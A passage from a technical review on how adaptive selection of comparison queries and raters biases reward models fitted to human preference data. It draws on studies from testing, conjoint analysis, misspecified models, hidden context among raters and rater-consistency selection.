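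Fitting a separate model to each part of a dataset can have the same effect as discarding data. *IRT and MIRT Models for Item Parameter Estimation With Multidimensional Multistage Tests* (Jewsbury and van Rijn, 2020) examines tests that measure several abilities, with each item measuring only one. Analysts commonly fit a separate model for each ability. This can work for a fixed test, but it gives unacceptable estimates when the test routes people by their answers, because each model then lacks some of the answers that determined the route. The same problem can arise when a project uses a rater's answers about both helpfulness and harmlessness to choose that rater's next pair, then fits a separate reward model for each.

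Whether the selection can be ignored also depends on the fitting method. Conditional maximum likelihood, a popular method for the Rasch model, removes each person's ability from the calculation by conditioning on their total score. Steinfeld and Robitzsch, in *Estimating Item Parameters in Multistage Designs With the tmt Package in R*, cite the finding that the original version is severely biased for tests that route people between stages, because it doesn't account for how routing limits the patterns of answers that could have produced a given score. A modified version accounts for this, and its bias disappears in large samples.

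### Tests that measure several traits at once

Preference learning resembles multidimensional testing because each comparison may involve caution, warmth and length at once. Han and Guo (2014), in *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption*, argue that multidimensional adaptive tests violate Rubin's condition. When a test uses the correlation between two traits to choose items, a person's answers about one trait affect which items they get about the other. Han and Guo conclude that whether an answer is missing then depends partly on unobserved data.

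They simulated 10,000 people with two traits that correlated at 0.71. Each person answered 30 of 300 items, which the computer picked either at random or by one of two adaptive rules. One rule maximised the determinant of the information matrix, much as D-optimal design does. Trait estimates were more accurate with the adaptive rules. With the determinant rule, the correlation between true and estimated scores was about 0.94 for both traits, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for random items. But item estimates were much less reliable. For overall discrimination, the correlation between true and estimated values fell from 0.76 with random items to 0.25 with the determinant rule and 0.31 with the other adaptive rule.

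Han and Guo's explanation is doubtful. Their computer picked items using recorded answers, a correlation set in advance and a count of how often it had used each item, none of which depends on answers that people didn't give. Jewsbury and colleagues hold that such data meet Rubin's condition, as long as the fitted model includes all the traits. The results fit this view better, because the errors under the determinant rule were large but mostly unsystematic. The average bias in the items' slopes was −0.03 for one trait and −0.06 for the other, smaller than the −0.16 and −0.19 with random items. A more likely cause of the large errors is that adaptive selection gives each item mainly to people near its own level, and it is hard to estimate a slope from people at about the same level. Ignorable selection can therefore still produce data that are poor for some purposes.

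### The dispute over near-tied products

Market researchers argued about the same question in the 2000s. Conjoint analysis uses buyers' comparisons of whole products to estimate how much they value each feature. Sawtooth Software's widely used adaptive version asked respondents about pairs they seemed to value about equally, much as an entropy rule would. Respondents rated on a scale how strongly they preferred one product to the other.

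Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that this method inflates the estimated weights, and inflates small ones proportionally more. They simulated 1,000 respondents who all gave ten features of a laptop bag the same true weights of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each answered 20 adaptively chosen questions, with errors that averaged zero. On average, the feature with a true weight of 10 was estimated at 11.8 (18 per cent too high) and the one with a weight of 100 at 111.6 (12 per cent too high). Price was among the features with a small weight, so the estimates understated what people would pay for the valuable ones. Respondents were willing to pay $150 for the best feature, but the estimate was $142, so a manufacturer who could add it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

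Hauser and Toubia attribute the bias to a winner's curse. In an auction where nobody knows an object's true value, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Similarly, a rule that selects pairs with the smallest estimated gap from a large pool will select some that are close and others that only look close because of errors in earlier answers. On average, the true gap is therefore larger than the estimate, and so is the gap reported in the answer.

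An example with two features shows how this pushes the weights up. Suppose a pocket is worth 30 points and a handle 20, and the first answer is off by either +20 or −20. The first question compares a bag that has only the pocket with one that has only the handle. The true gap is 10, so the answer is either 30 or −10. The next question measures whichever feature now seems less valuable, and its answer is right on average.

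- If the first answer is 30, the handle seems less valuable. The second question puts it at 20, and adding the gap puts the pocket at 50.
- If the first answer is −10, the pocket seems less valuable. The second question puts it at 30, which puts the handle at 40.

Over many respondents, the estimates average 40 for the pocket and 30 for the handle. Both are 10 points too high, which is a third of the pocket's value but half of the handle's. Always measuring the handle second would have given the correct averages of 30 and 20. Hauser and Toubia's technical appendix contains a proof for any error distribution with an average of zero.

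They tested the explanation in several ways. Dropping the preference for near-ties reduced the average bias from 4.21 points to 0.11, on weights that averaged about 50. In the most direct test, they kept the adaptively chosen questions but drew new random errors for the answers. The questions were still near-ties, but their selection was now unrelated to the errors in the data, and the bias was no longer statistically significant.

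Evidence from real respondents is weaker. In a study of laptop bags, 88 people answered 16 fixed questions and 80 answered 16 adaptive ones. The adaptive estimates were 42 per cent higher on average. The handle's estimated weight was 55.5 with adaptive questions and 28.0 with fixed ones, a large enough difference to change whether people appeared willing to pay $20 for it. However, the two groups were small and may have had different tastes, and the tendency for small weights to grow more was not statistically significant. The gap was also far larger than the one in the simulation, so other causes probably contributed. Hauser and Toubia call the comparison only suggestive, and estimate that the bias is usually about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers.

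One of Hauser and Toubia's remedies is to ask people which product they would choose instead of how strongly they prefer one. Near-ties are useful for choice questions because the information from a choice depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking one of the products, and this is largest when p is one half. Asking about near-ties brings no such gain with graded answers, and in the simulation it made the questions about a quarter less efficient than a fixed design. When Hauser and Toubia simulated an adaptive method for choice questions, they found no significant difference in bias from fixed questions. This is reassuring for most preference data, where raters pick a response, but it is one simulation of one method with 200 respondents. Projects that ask raters how much better a response is are closer to the original problem, which involved graded answers.

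### Why both sides can be right

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* with the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information that the data provide about the parameters. The selection terms don't involve the parameters, so once the data are collected, an analyst who follows this principle can ignore how the questions were chosen. Bayesian analysis follows the principle automatically.

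Danaf and colleagues, who agree with this reply, add that the simulation wrongly left data out of the fit. Sawtooth's method began by asking people directly how important each feature was and used those ratings to pick the comparisons, but Hauser and Toubia fitted the model without the ratings. The criticism is fair, but the bias can occur even when no data is left out. In the example of the pocket and the handle, the fit includes every answer and the model is correct, yet the average estimates are still too high.

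The two sides mean different things by a good estimate. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that bias is a property of a procedure, the difference between the truth and the average estimate over many imagined repetitions. Likelihood and Bayesian inference use only the observed data, and bias has no place in them. Rubin's paper had already made this distinction. For inference about repeated samples, he also required that the data be "observed at random", which roughly means that the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the recorded answers either. Adaptive selection violates this condition because it is designed to choose queries based on earlier answers.

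The term "missing at random" is similarly used in two senses. Seaman and colleagues show that some statisticians apply it only to the dataset in hand, while others apply it to every dataset the same procedure could have produced. Suppose a pipeline deletes any answer that contradicts a senior reviewer, and in one run no answer does. The rule deletes nothing in that run, so the condition holds in the first sense, but it fails in the second because other runs would have lost answers.

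The likelihood argument implies that, under fairly general conditions, estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. In the laptop bag example, the bias vanishes if 1,000 people share the same weights and a single model is fitted to all their answers. Half of them gave a first answer of 30 and half gave −10, which averages to the true gap of 10. Answers to the handle questions average 20 and answers to the pocket questions average 30, so all three averages match the true weights. The bias arose from fitting a separate model to each person's two answers and then averaging the results.

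The same can happen with choices. Suppose raters are evenly split between responses A and B on every pair in a set. A pipeline asks one rater about each pair and asks a second only if the first picks B. The share of a pair's raters who choose A will be 100 per cent for half of the pairs, 50 per cent for a quarter and zero for the other quarter, which averages 62.5 per cent. But if the developer pools the answers from all the pairs, half are for A.

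Reward models usually fit one set of parameters to tens of thousands of pooled answers, so Liu, Otter and Allenby's view is more likely to hold for the qualities that most comparisons involve. Hauser and Toubia's warning applies more to what the model has to learn from a few adaptively chosen answers, such as the adjustment for one rater or a rare type of content.

Pooling is safe only if the model also allows for differences between people. When Hauser and Toubia gave their simulated respondents different weights and ran a single regression on all the answers, the estimated average weight was 41 per cent too low. People who care little about a feature are more likely to get a question that isolates it, so they supply a disproportionate share of the answers about it. Redrawing the errors made no difference this time, but redrawing the respondents' tastes while keeping the same questions brought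 the estimate to within 2 per cent of the true value.

Even when the likelihood is correct, the model's estimates can be misleading for a while. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that want to know one quantity when others also affect the answers. For example, a developer might want the weight raters put on caution when cautious responses also tend to be longer. If the model starts out nearly certain that length doesn't matter, but raters in fact like length, it will attribute their choices to caution, and its estimate can move away from the truth as answers arrive. The paper proves that in extreme cases no finite amount of data is enough to learn the right value. More commonly, the learner recovers once it has a good estimate of the other quantity, here the weight on length. A rule that seeks information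 only about caution may be slow to produce that estimate, so the developer has to decide how many questions to use for learning about length, even though the goal is to learn the weight on caution.

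## Judging the damage when one reward model is fitted to people who differ

Query selection stops affecting the fitted reward only if the reward model correctly describes how people answer. A misspecified model can't match the true preferences at any setting of its parameters. More answers bring it closer to the best approximation, but which approximation is best depends on which pairs people compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) analyzes what reward the fit produces from whatever comparisons a developer has, without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

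### Why the mix of pairs matters even with unlimited answers

Suppose a reward model has a single weight w, and the data contain several types of pair. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the data, its two responses differ by xᵢ on the feature in question, and a fraction pᵢ of raters choose the first response. With unlimited answers, maximum likelihood picks the w that solves

Σ qᵢ xᵢ (pᵢ − σ(w xᵢ)) = 0

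where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. If some value of w matches every pᵢ, all the brackets are zero and the shares qᵢ have no effect. If no value does, the errors must cancel on average, and the shares determine how much each error counts.

Suppose an assistant gets factual prompts 80 per cent of the time and emotional ones 20 per cent. For factual prompts, brevity has a weight of +1, so 73 per cent of raters choose the shorter of two responses that differ by one unit of brevity. For emotional prompts the weight is −1.5, and 18 per cent choose the shorter one. A reward model with one weight for brevity has to make the same prediction for both kinds of prompt.

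If the data follow actual use, raters choose the shorter response 62 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of about +0.50. If half of the data come from emotional prompts, they choose it 46 per cent of the time, and the weight is about −0.17. The weight becomes negative once emotional prompts exceed 42 per cent of the data. A language model trained on the second reward would learn to write longer answers to factual questions, although most people want shorter ones.

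An adaptive rule could produce the even split for reasons unrelated to brevity. For example, responses to emotional prompts may vary more in tone, which would make the ensemble's predictions about them less certain. A reward model with a separate brevity weight for each kind of prompt would recover +1 and −1.5 from either mix.

The weight can also change when the prompts and the raters stay the same. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give caution a weight of +2 and 40 per cent give it −2, so that the average weight is 0.4. The fitted weight depends on how far apart the responses are:

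| Difference in caution | Share choosing the more cautious response | Fitted weight per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 51.0% | 0.40 |
| 1 unit | 57.6% | 0.31 |
| 2 units | 59.6% | 0.20 |
| 3 units | 60.0% | 0.13 |

When two responses differ by three units, nearly everyone chooses according to their own taste, so the vote can't move beyond 60 to 40 however far apart the responses are. As the difference grows, fitting the model to the same vote gives a smaller weight per unit.

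A different caution weight can change which response the model ranks higher. Suppose everyone gives clarity a weight of 0.2, and one response has one more unit of caution and one less unit of clarity than its rival. The model ranks that response above its rival if the caution weight is 0.31, but below it if the weight is 0.13. In a direct comparison, 55 per cent of these raters would choose the more cautious response. A rule that selects for large gaps in quality may well collect the widely spaced pairs, while an entropy rule collects the close ones, so two developers could ask the same people and learn different weights.

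### Splitting the error into parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a misspecified model's prediction error into three terms. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best predictor that the model can provide for the target mix, and f̂ the predictor fitted to the selected data. Averaged over the target mix, the squared error is

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

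The terms on the right are the misspecification bias, the estimation bias and the amplification. Misspecification bias does not depend on the data the developer collects. Estimation bias is the distance between the fitted predictor and the best one available, f̄. Amplification is positive when these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they tend to offset each other. Because f̄ is the best available predictor, negative amplification can at most cancel out the estimation bias.

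In the brevity example, the true value is 0.73 for factual prompts and 0.18 for emotional ones. The best single prediction for the target mix is 0.62, but the even split produces 0.46. The misspecification bias is 0.048, the estimation bias is 0.027 and the amplification is zero, for a total error of 0.075. More than a third of the error comes from the mix of prompts. The estimation bias stays at 0.027 even with unlimited answers because the data keep coming from the wrong mix, whereas it would normally shrink as answers accumulate.

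The density ratio measures how far the mix is off. It is the share of a type of pair in the target mix divided by its share in the data. With the even split, it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for factual prompts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for emotional ones. Developers can use the same ratio as an importance weight when they refit the model. Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in which the largest density ratio, C, multiplies everything else:

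error ≤ C × (B² + a term that shrinks with more answers + an adjustment for amplification)

B is the largest gap between f̄ and the truth for any type of pair. If the model is correct, B is zero and enough answers can make up for a lopsided sample. If the model is wrong, B is an error that no amount of data can remove, and C multiplies it. C is 1.6 with the even split, but it would be 8 if factual prompts made up a tenth of the data. The limit is more useful for showing what matters than for estimating the damage. In the brevity example it is about 0.39, five times the actual error, and Tang and colleagues leave open how tight it is in general.

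A lopsided mix can also expose errors in a language model that stands in for the raters. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge can be well calibrated on a reference mix of comparisons but not on an adaptively selected one. For instance, a judge might predict a 60 per cent preference for every pair in a large set when the true figure is 70 per cent for half of them and 50 per cent for the rest. The judge is right on average across the whole set, but if the selection rule takes four fifths of its pairs from the 50 per cent half, people's actual preference averages 54 per cent and the judge's prediction is 6 points too high.

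### A selection rule that allows for a wrong model

Tang and colleagues turn their analysis into a selection rule called R-IDeA, for representative, informative and de-amplifying. It multiplies three factors:

score = (expected information gain) × (1 − λ D_new/D_old) × σ((|f̂ − g| − τ)/κ)

D_old measures the distance between the data collected so far and the target mix, and D_new measures the same distance with the candidate added. λ controls how much the change in distance affects the candidate's score. With λ = 0.5, the information gain is multiplied by 0.6 for a candidate that brings the data 20 per cent closer to the target mix, and by 0.4 for one that moves them 20 per cent further away. With λ = 1, the factors are 0.2 and −0.2. A simpler version of the rule, R-I, adds nothing further.

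The last factor is meant to favour questions where the estimation error adds to the misspecification error (amplification), because new answers there should reduce the overlap between the two. The best predictor f̄ is unknown, so the algorithm trains a substitute, g, to fit the recorded answers while staying at least τ away from the current predictor f̂. It then favours questions on which g and f̂ are far apart (κ only smooths the cutoff). However, the distance between g and f̂ doesn't reveal the direction of either error, so this factor tracks amplification less closely than the theory suggests.

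Tang and colleagues ran three experiments in which the model was wrong:

- Fitting a straight line to a curve, with ten measurements.
- Locating two sound sources with 30 measurements, using wrong values for the strength of the signal and the background.
- Choosing ten times over 24 hours to take blood samples, with a model that assumed two routes of drug absorption when there was only one.

R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three, ahead of random selection and of a rule based on information gain alone. When the model was correct, lopsided data did little harm.

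The reason for R-IDeA's success is less clear. In the sound and blood experiments, it collected the least representative data of all the methods, which is hard to reconcile with the role of the density ratio. Tang and colleagues attribute its success in those experiments to de-amplification, but that can't explain its advantage in the straight-line experiment. When f̄ is the best-fitting line for the target mix, its errors are uncorrelated with the difference between any two lines, so the amplification term is zero. The advantage must therefore come from a smaller estimation bias.

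R-IDeA's results also depend heavily on its settings. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random selection in the blood experiment and in a version of the curve experiment with a more severe mismatch. With λ = 1, it did worse in the sound experiment. Tang and colleagues have no systematic way of choosing λ or τ, and a developer would probably need a set of randomly drawn answers to choose them. No one has tested R-IDeA on people's comparisons.

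### How the damage grows with the model's error

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured how the damage depends on the size of the model's error. They began with curves, where the cause of the damage is easy to see. When fitting a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range. If the true relationship is a curve, a line fitted to the ends misses the middle.

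In 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, the true relationship was quadratic. Quadratic and cubic models, which can both match such a curve, reached the best possible fit sooner with adaptive selection than with random selection. A straight-line model predicted new data less well when its measurements were selected adaptively than when they were selected at random. The damage, measured as the percentage by which the loss exceeded that of the best-fitting line, increased with the gap between that line and the true curve.

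In this kind of regression, the best measurement points don't depend on the answers, so every straight-line model used the same points. That lopsided sample did more harm when the model was further from the truth.

Sloman and colleagues then simulated people choosing between a gamble and nothing. Each of the 200 gambles offered a gain G with probability p and a loss of size L otherwise. The model assumed expected utility theory, with a single parameter α:

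V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

The higher V is, the more likely the person is to take the gamble. The simulated people instead followed prospect theory, a psychological model, so they distorted probabilities and counted losses up to twice as heavily as gains.

The model gives an even chance of winning or losing $10 a value of zero for every α, so it predicts that people accept the gamble half the time. A person with α = 0.5 who counts losses double accepts only about 17 per cent of the time. Because the prediction is the same for every α, the gamble has zero information gain. A rule that selects queries by information gain would therefore never choose it, even though the answers would show that the model is wrong.

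When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive selection learned faster than random selection and ended up equally accurate. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive selection led to worse predictions than random selection across all 200 gambles. The damage again tended to grow with misspecification, though less consistently than for the curves.

One remedy was to assume that the answers contain more noise than they really do. In the straight-line experiment, raising the assumed noise tenfold removed the damage even with the original measurement points, which shows that the benefit came from less confident predictions rather than better questions. The same approach helped with the gambles. But assuming more noise also makes the model learn less from each answer, so adaptive selection saves fewer questions.

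### Moral judgements that change or vary

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, looked at judgements about harm to other people, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They cite a study in which people answered 60 such comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants changed how much weight they gave to patients' features from one day to the next. For some of the repeated comparisons, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

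Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people per setting, each of whom answered between 5 and 50 comparisons of cases with 3 to 15 features. They compared random questions with two adaptive rules. One picked the pair closest to the current model's decision boundary, much as an entropy rule does, and the other used information gain. They fitted a separate linear model to each person's answers and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons.

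In the first set of simulations, people changed their minds partway through. Some dropped all but one feature, some began to consider more features, and others switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both adaptive rules did better than random questions. With five features, information gain usually did so again within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive rules often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions based partly on answers that no longer described the person.

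Next, the linear model was wrong because some people followed if-then rules, some gave one feature more weight when another was present, and others used information the model didn't have. Adaptive selection kept its lead when the model lacked only a few interactions or features, but lost it as more went missing. For people who followed if-then rules, information gain was slightly better than random selection when there were many features, but neither adaptive rule helped when there were few.

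The effect of noise depended on its source. When people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes in close cases, information gain performed best even at high noise levels, and at one such level its lead began after 20 comparisons. The tipping-point rule lost its advantage as the noise increased. When people's weights changed at random before each answer, neither rule had an advantage at almost any noise level.

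This last case is the most relevant to reward models that pool answers from many raters, because a fitting algorithm can't distinguish one person whose weights change at random before every answer from a crowd in which a different person answers each question. Adaptive selection did no harm in this case, but it didn't reduce the number of questions needed either.

Misspecification clearly harmed adaptive selection in the gambles, but in these simulations it mostly removed the benefit of adaptive selection. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, whereas Sloman and colleagues used a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Both studies used simulated people with simple preferences, so they show how adaptive selection can fail but not how often it fails with real raters.

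### What pooled comparisons recover

When raters differ, one can describe more exactly what a single reward model learns. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

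BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum is over all N possible responses. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over its alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score, so the result is not caused by too little data or too simple a model.

A Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response but can miss how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The assistant could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 80 per cent of customers who have high incomes find this information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while it has a value of +10 for the rest. Its average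 value is +1.2, but the assistant learns to leave it out because 80 per cent of the answers favour doing so.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. It can fail to match when some responses divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

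The formula averages over alternatives, so the result can depend on which alternatives people see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of people and three responses:

| Response | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
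| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a direct comparison, 50.2 per cent of people choose response 2 over response 1. But against response 3, response 1 wins 57 per cent of the time and response 2 only 52 per cent. The more often response 3 appears in the data, the higher the fitted model scores response 1 relative to response 2. If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the model ranks response 2 first. At 4 per cent, it ranks response 1 first. The people and their preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more answers in the same proportions won't change either ranking.

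Shirali and colleagues prove their version of the theorem for direct preference optimisation and note that similar conclusions hold for reward models. They assume the responses being compared come from a fixed distribution. An adaptive rule chooses both responses in a pair together and changes its choices over time, so the fitted ranking need not follow a simple average. But a Bradley-Terry fit that gives each response its own score still matches the number of wins each response had against the opponents it met, so the scores depend on which opponents were chosen.

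A survey example suggests that such flips could happen with real preferences. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each possible answer, then calculated the Borda ranking. When all answers appeared equally often in the comparisons, "not too likely" came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. A moderate change in how often the answers appeared put a different one first. The example doesn't show how common such flips are, because Shirali and colleagues picked the question as an illustration and inferred the comparisons from people's single answers.

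Hidden context also affects safety training. In Anthropic's public dataset, raters judged about half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and a model trained on both gets no information about which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for one trained on both. They tested no other mixes, but an adaptive rule that drew more pairs from one half would presumably move the 25 per cent figure towards the figure for that half alone.

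### Whether flexible reward models solve the problem

Reward models are usually large neural networks, which can represent far more than a single weight for brevity. This is a good answer to the brevity example, because the network reads the prompt and can learn that people want short answers to factual questions and longer ones to emotional messages. With enough prompts of both kinds, their proportions would matter much less.

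Even a flexible network needs data on each kind of prompt, and its predictions are guesses for any kind that the selection rule picks too rarely. Many selection rules also rely on local approximations of how much information an answer provides, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

A larger network doesn't help with the caution example, because without the rater's identity it still gives each response one score for everyone. If three responses have caution levels of 0, 1 and 3, and raters split 60 to 40 as before, the score gap must be 0.31 between levels 0 and 1, and 0.40 between levels 0 and 3, to match the votes. That implies a gap of about 0.10 between levels 1 and 3, which predicts that 52 per cent choose the more cautious response, but 60 per cent actually do. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the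 result depends on which comparisons people answered most.

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information for an algorithm to identify different types of rater and fit a separate reward model to each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, explain that infinitely many different mixtures of raters can produce the same answers. For example, half of one crowd might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while a second crowd is split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both crowds, but everyone's second choice is B in the first crowd and A in the second.

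Halpern and colleagues therefore settle for a small set of reward models that together reproduce how raters split on each pair of responses. They don't claim that the models correspond to real groups of raters. If 70 per cent of raters prefer a response, models with 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher than the alternative. This preserves disagreement that a single score would hide. The method still depends on the choice of pairs, because it measures the match on responses drawn from a particular language model. A set tuned on adaptively selected pairs may match raters less well on other pairs.

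Siththaranjan and colleagues detect the problem with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Developers can then estimate how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains. In one version, the figure was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer can treat a low figure as a warning that the model is missing something, but can't tell from it what is missing.

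Asking people to compare more than two responses at once can supply some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues for three-way comparisons. In the example of the two crowds, asking for a favourite among all three responses would be enough to tell the crowds apart, because people in the first would name A or C and people in the second would name B or C.

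*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each answer takes. The idea comes from a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response time can indicate how strong a preference is, while the choice shows only which option someone prefers. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering, which may not hold if some raters are more careful than others.

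Linking answers from the same person also helps, even if the developer knows nothing else about them. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first crowd, but C to B in the second, so two linked answers are enough to tell the crowds apart. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much raters differ on each pair, then use that estimate to correct the fit. The correction is approximate, but it requires only one extra answer from the same rater for each comparison.

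## Deciding whose answers to collect

Most selection rules choose a pair of responses and leave the choice of rater to chance. Some pipelines choose the rater too. Others draw from a pool in which each candidate question is already assigned to a particular rater, so ranking the questions also ranks the raters. In both designs, the selection rule affects how much each group of raters contributes to the reward model.

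### Consistency and information

Models of how raters differ commonly give each rater a consistency parameter, β, which multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. At a gap of 1, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the chance of picking the higher-scoring response from 73 to 88 per cent. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate β for each topic, since the same person may judge some subjects more reliably than others. A 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues also describes models that calculate β from a rater's demographic or other background information.

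The information one answer gives about the gap is β²p(1 − p), the same formula as for a test item, but with β in place of the item's discrimination.

On an even pair, p is 0.5 for everyone, so an answer gives 1 unit of information if the rater has β = 2 and 0.25 if the rater has β = 1. A developer would need four answers from the less consistent rater to learn as much as from one answer by the more consistent rater.

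The 2024 paper uses this formula to extend D-optimal design so that the algorithm chooses the pair and the rater together. One simulation collected 1,000 answers from 20 raters whose consistency ranged from 0 to 2. The average error in the estimated reward weights was 3.30 with random pairs and raters, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both.

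Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative. If the gap between two responses is 2, a rater with β = 2 picks the better one 98 per cent of the time, so the answer is almost certain in advance and provides only 0.07 units of information. A less consistent rater, with β = 1, provides 0.10 on the same question. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to have non-lawyers as well as lawyers compare answers to legal questions.

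However, the less consistent of these two raters is more informative only when the gap between the two responses' scores exceeds 1.66, and at that point this rater already picks the higher-scoring response 84 per cent of the time. On pairs without a clear winner, the rule asks the more consistent rater. Fitting the scores adds to the imbalance, because an answer about an evenly matched pair pushes on the estimated gap with a strength proportional to β. The less consistent rater therefore answers fewer of the close questions, and each of those answers has half as much influence on the fit as one from the other rater.

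This does no harm if everyone has the same preferences and some people are simply more careful, since all the answers are then evidence of the same reward. But β measures how well a person's answers agree with the shared reward, not how careful the person is. Suppose the shared reward favours short responses to both medical and legal prompts, while one group of raters wants short medical responses and full legal ones. The group may answer consistently, but its answers on legal prompts contradict the shared reward. Since β can't be negative in this model, the best fit for those answers is β = 0. An answer with β = 0 carries no information, so the rule would stop selecting the group for legal prompts, the only subject on which its preferences differ from the shared reward.

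Liu and colleagues tested their method on the PRISM dataset. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. They fitted reward models with a budget of 5,000 answers, then used each model to pick the best of several existing responses. People had rated the responses picked by the dual method's model at 69.7 on average, compared with 68.7 for the model from random selection. These averages cover all the prompts, so they don't show how each of the 14 groups fared.

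Consistency could also vary with a rater's first language, training or familiarity with the task. If it does, a rule that selects raters only by how informative their answers are will collect fewer answers from the less consistent groups. The reward model will then reflect those groups' preferences less well wherever they differ from everyone else's.

### Averages and the worst-served tenth

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who benefits from selection. The study used Roleplay, a set of collections of invented users, or personas. A language model supplies their preferences between responses. The African collection, for instance, has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each. A selection method could reveal a persona's own answer for 20 per cent of the comparisons, which stands in for asking a person. A small language model, Qwen3-4B,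 predicted the rest from the persona's profile.

Ding and colleagues score the resulting labels separately for each persona. The score is 100 per cent minus the average squared error, and a revealed answer has no error. If the small model gives a 0.7 probability to the response that a persona prefers, the squared error is 0.09. The table shows the average over all personas, followed by the average for the worst-served tenth:

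| Collection | Random | Entropy | Model disagreement | BAL-PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.53 / 81.81 | 86.75 / 81.83 | 87.37 / 83.60 | 87.02 / 83.36 |
| Asia | 85.04 / 81.65 | 86.18 / 82.26 | 86.86 / 83.63 | 86.40 / 83.24 |
| North America | 85.53 / 82.29 | 86.76 / 82.47 | 86.98 / 83.19 | 86.78 / 82.88 |
| Europe | 85.23 / 82.25 | 86.43 / 82.21 | 87.15 / 83.88 | 86.58 / 83.36 |

Selecting by entropy raised the average by more than a point in every collection but did much less for the worst-served tenth. In Africa the figure for that tenth barely moved, and in Europe it fell slightly. One likely reason is that entropy is low when the small model is confidently wrong about a persona, so that persona gets few questions.

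Model disagreement, here the variance between the predictions of three larger language models, raised both figures in all four collections. So did BAL-PM, a method that combines such disagreement with a preference for varied prompts. (The worst-served tenth can consist of different personas under each method, so these figures don't follow the same individuals.)

The pattern was different when Ding and colleagues repeated the test with real people's answers from OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice survey responses. They used 3,130 Americans from four regions, with 30 questions each. In every region, selecting questions by model disagreement raised the average score compared with random selection but lowered the score of the worst-served tenth by 0.8 to 2.3 points. A developer who looked only at the averages would therefore have preferred disagreement to random selection. Entropy lowered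 the average in three regions and the worst-served tenth's score in three.

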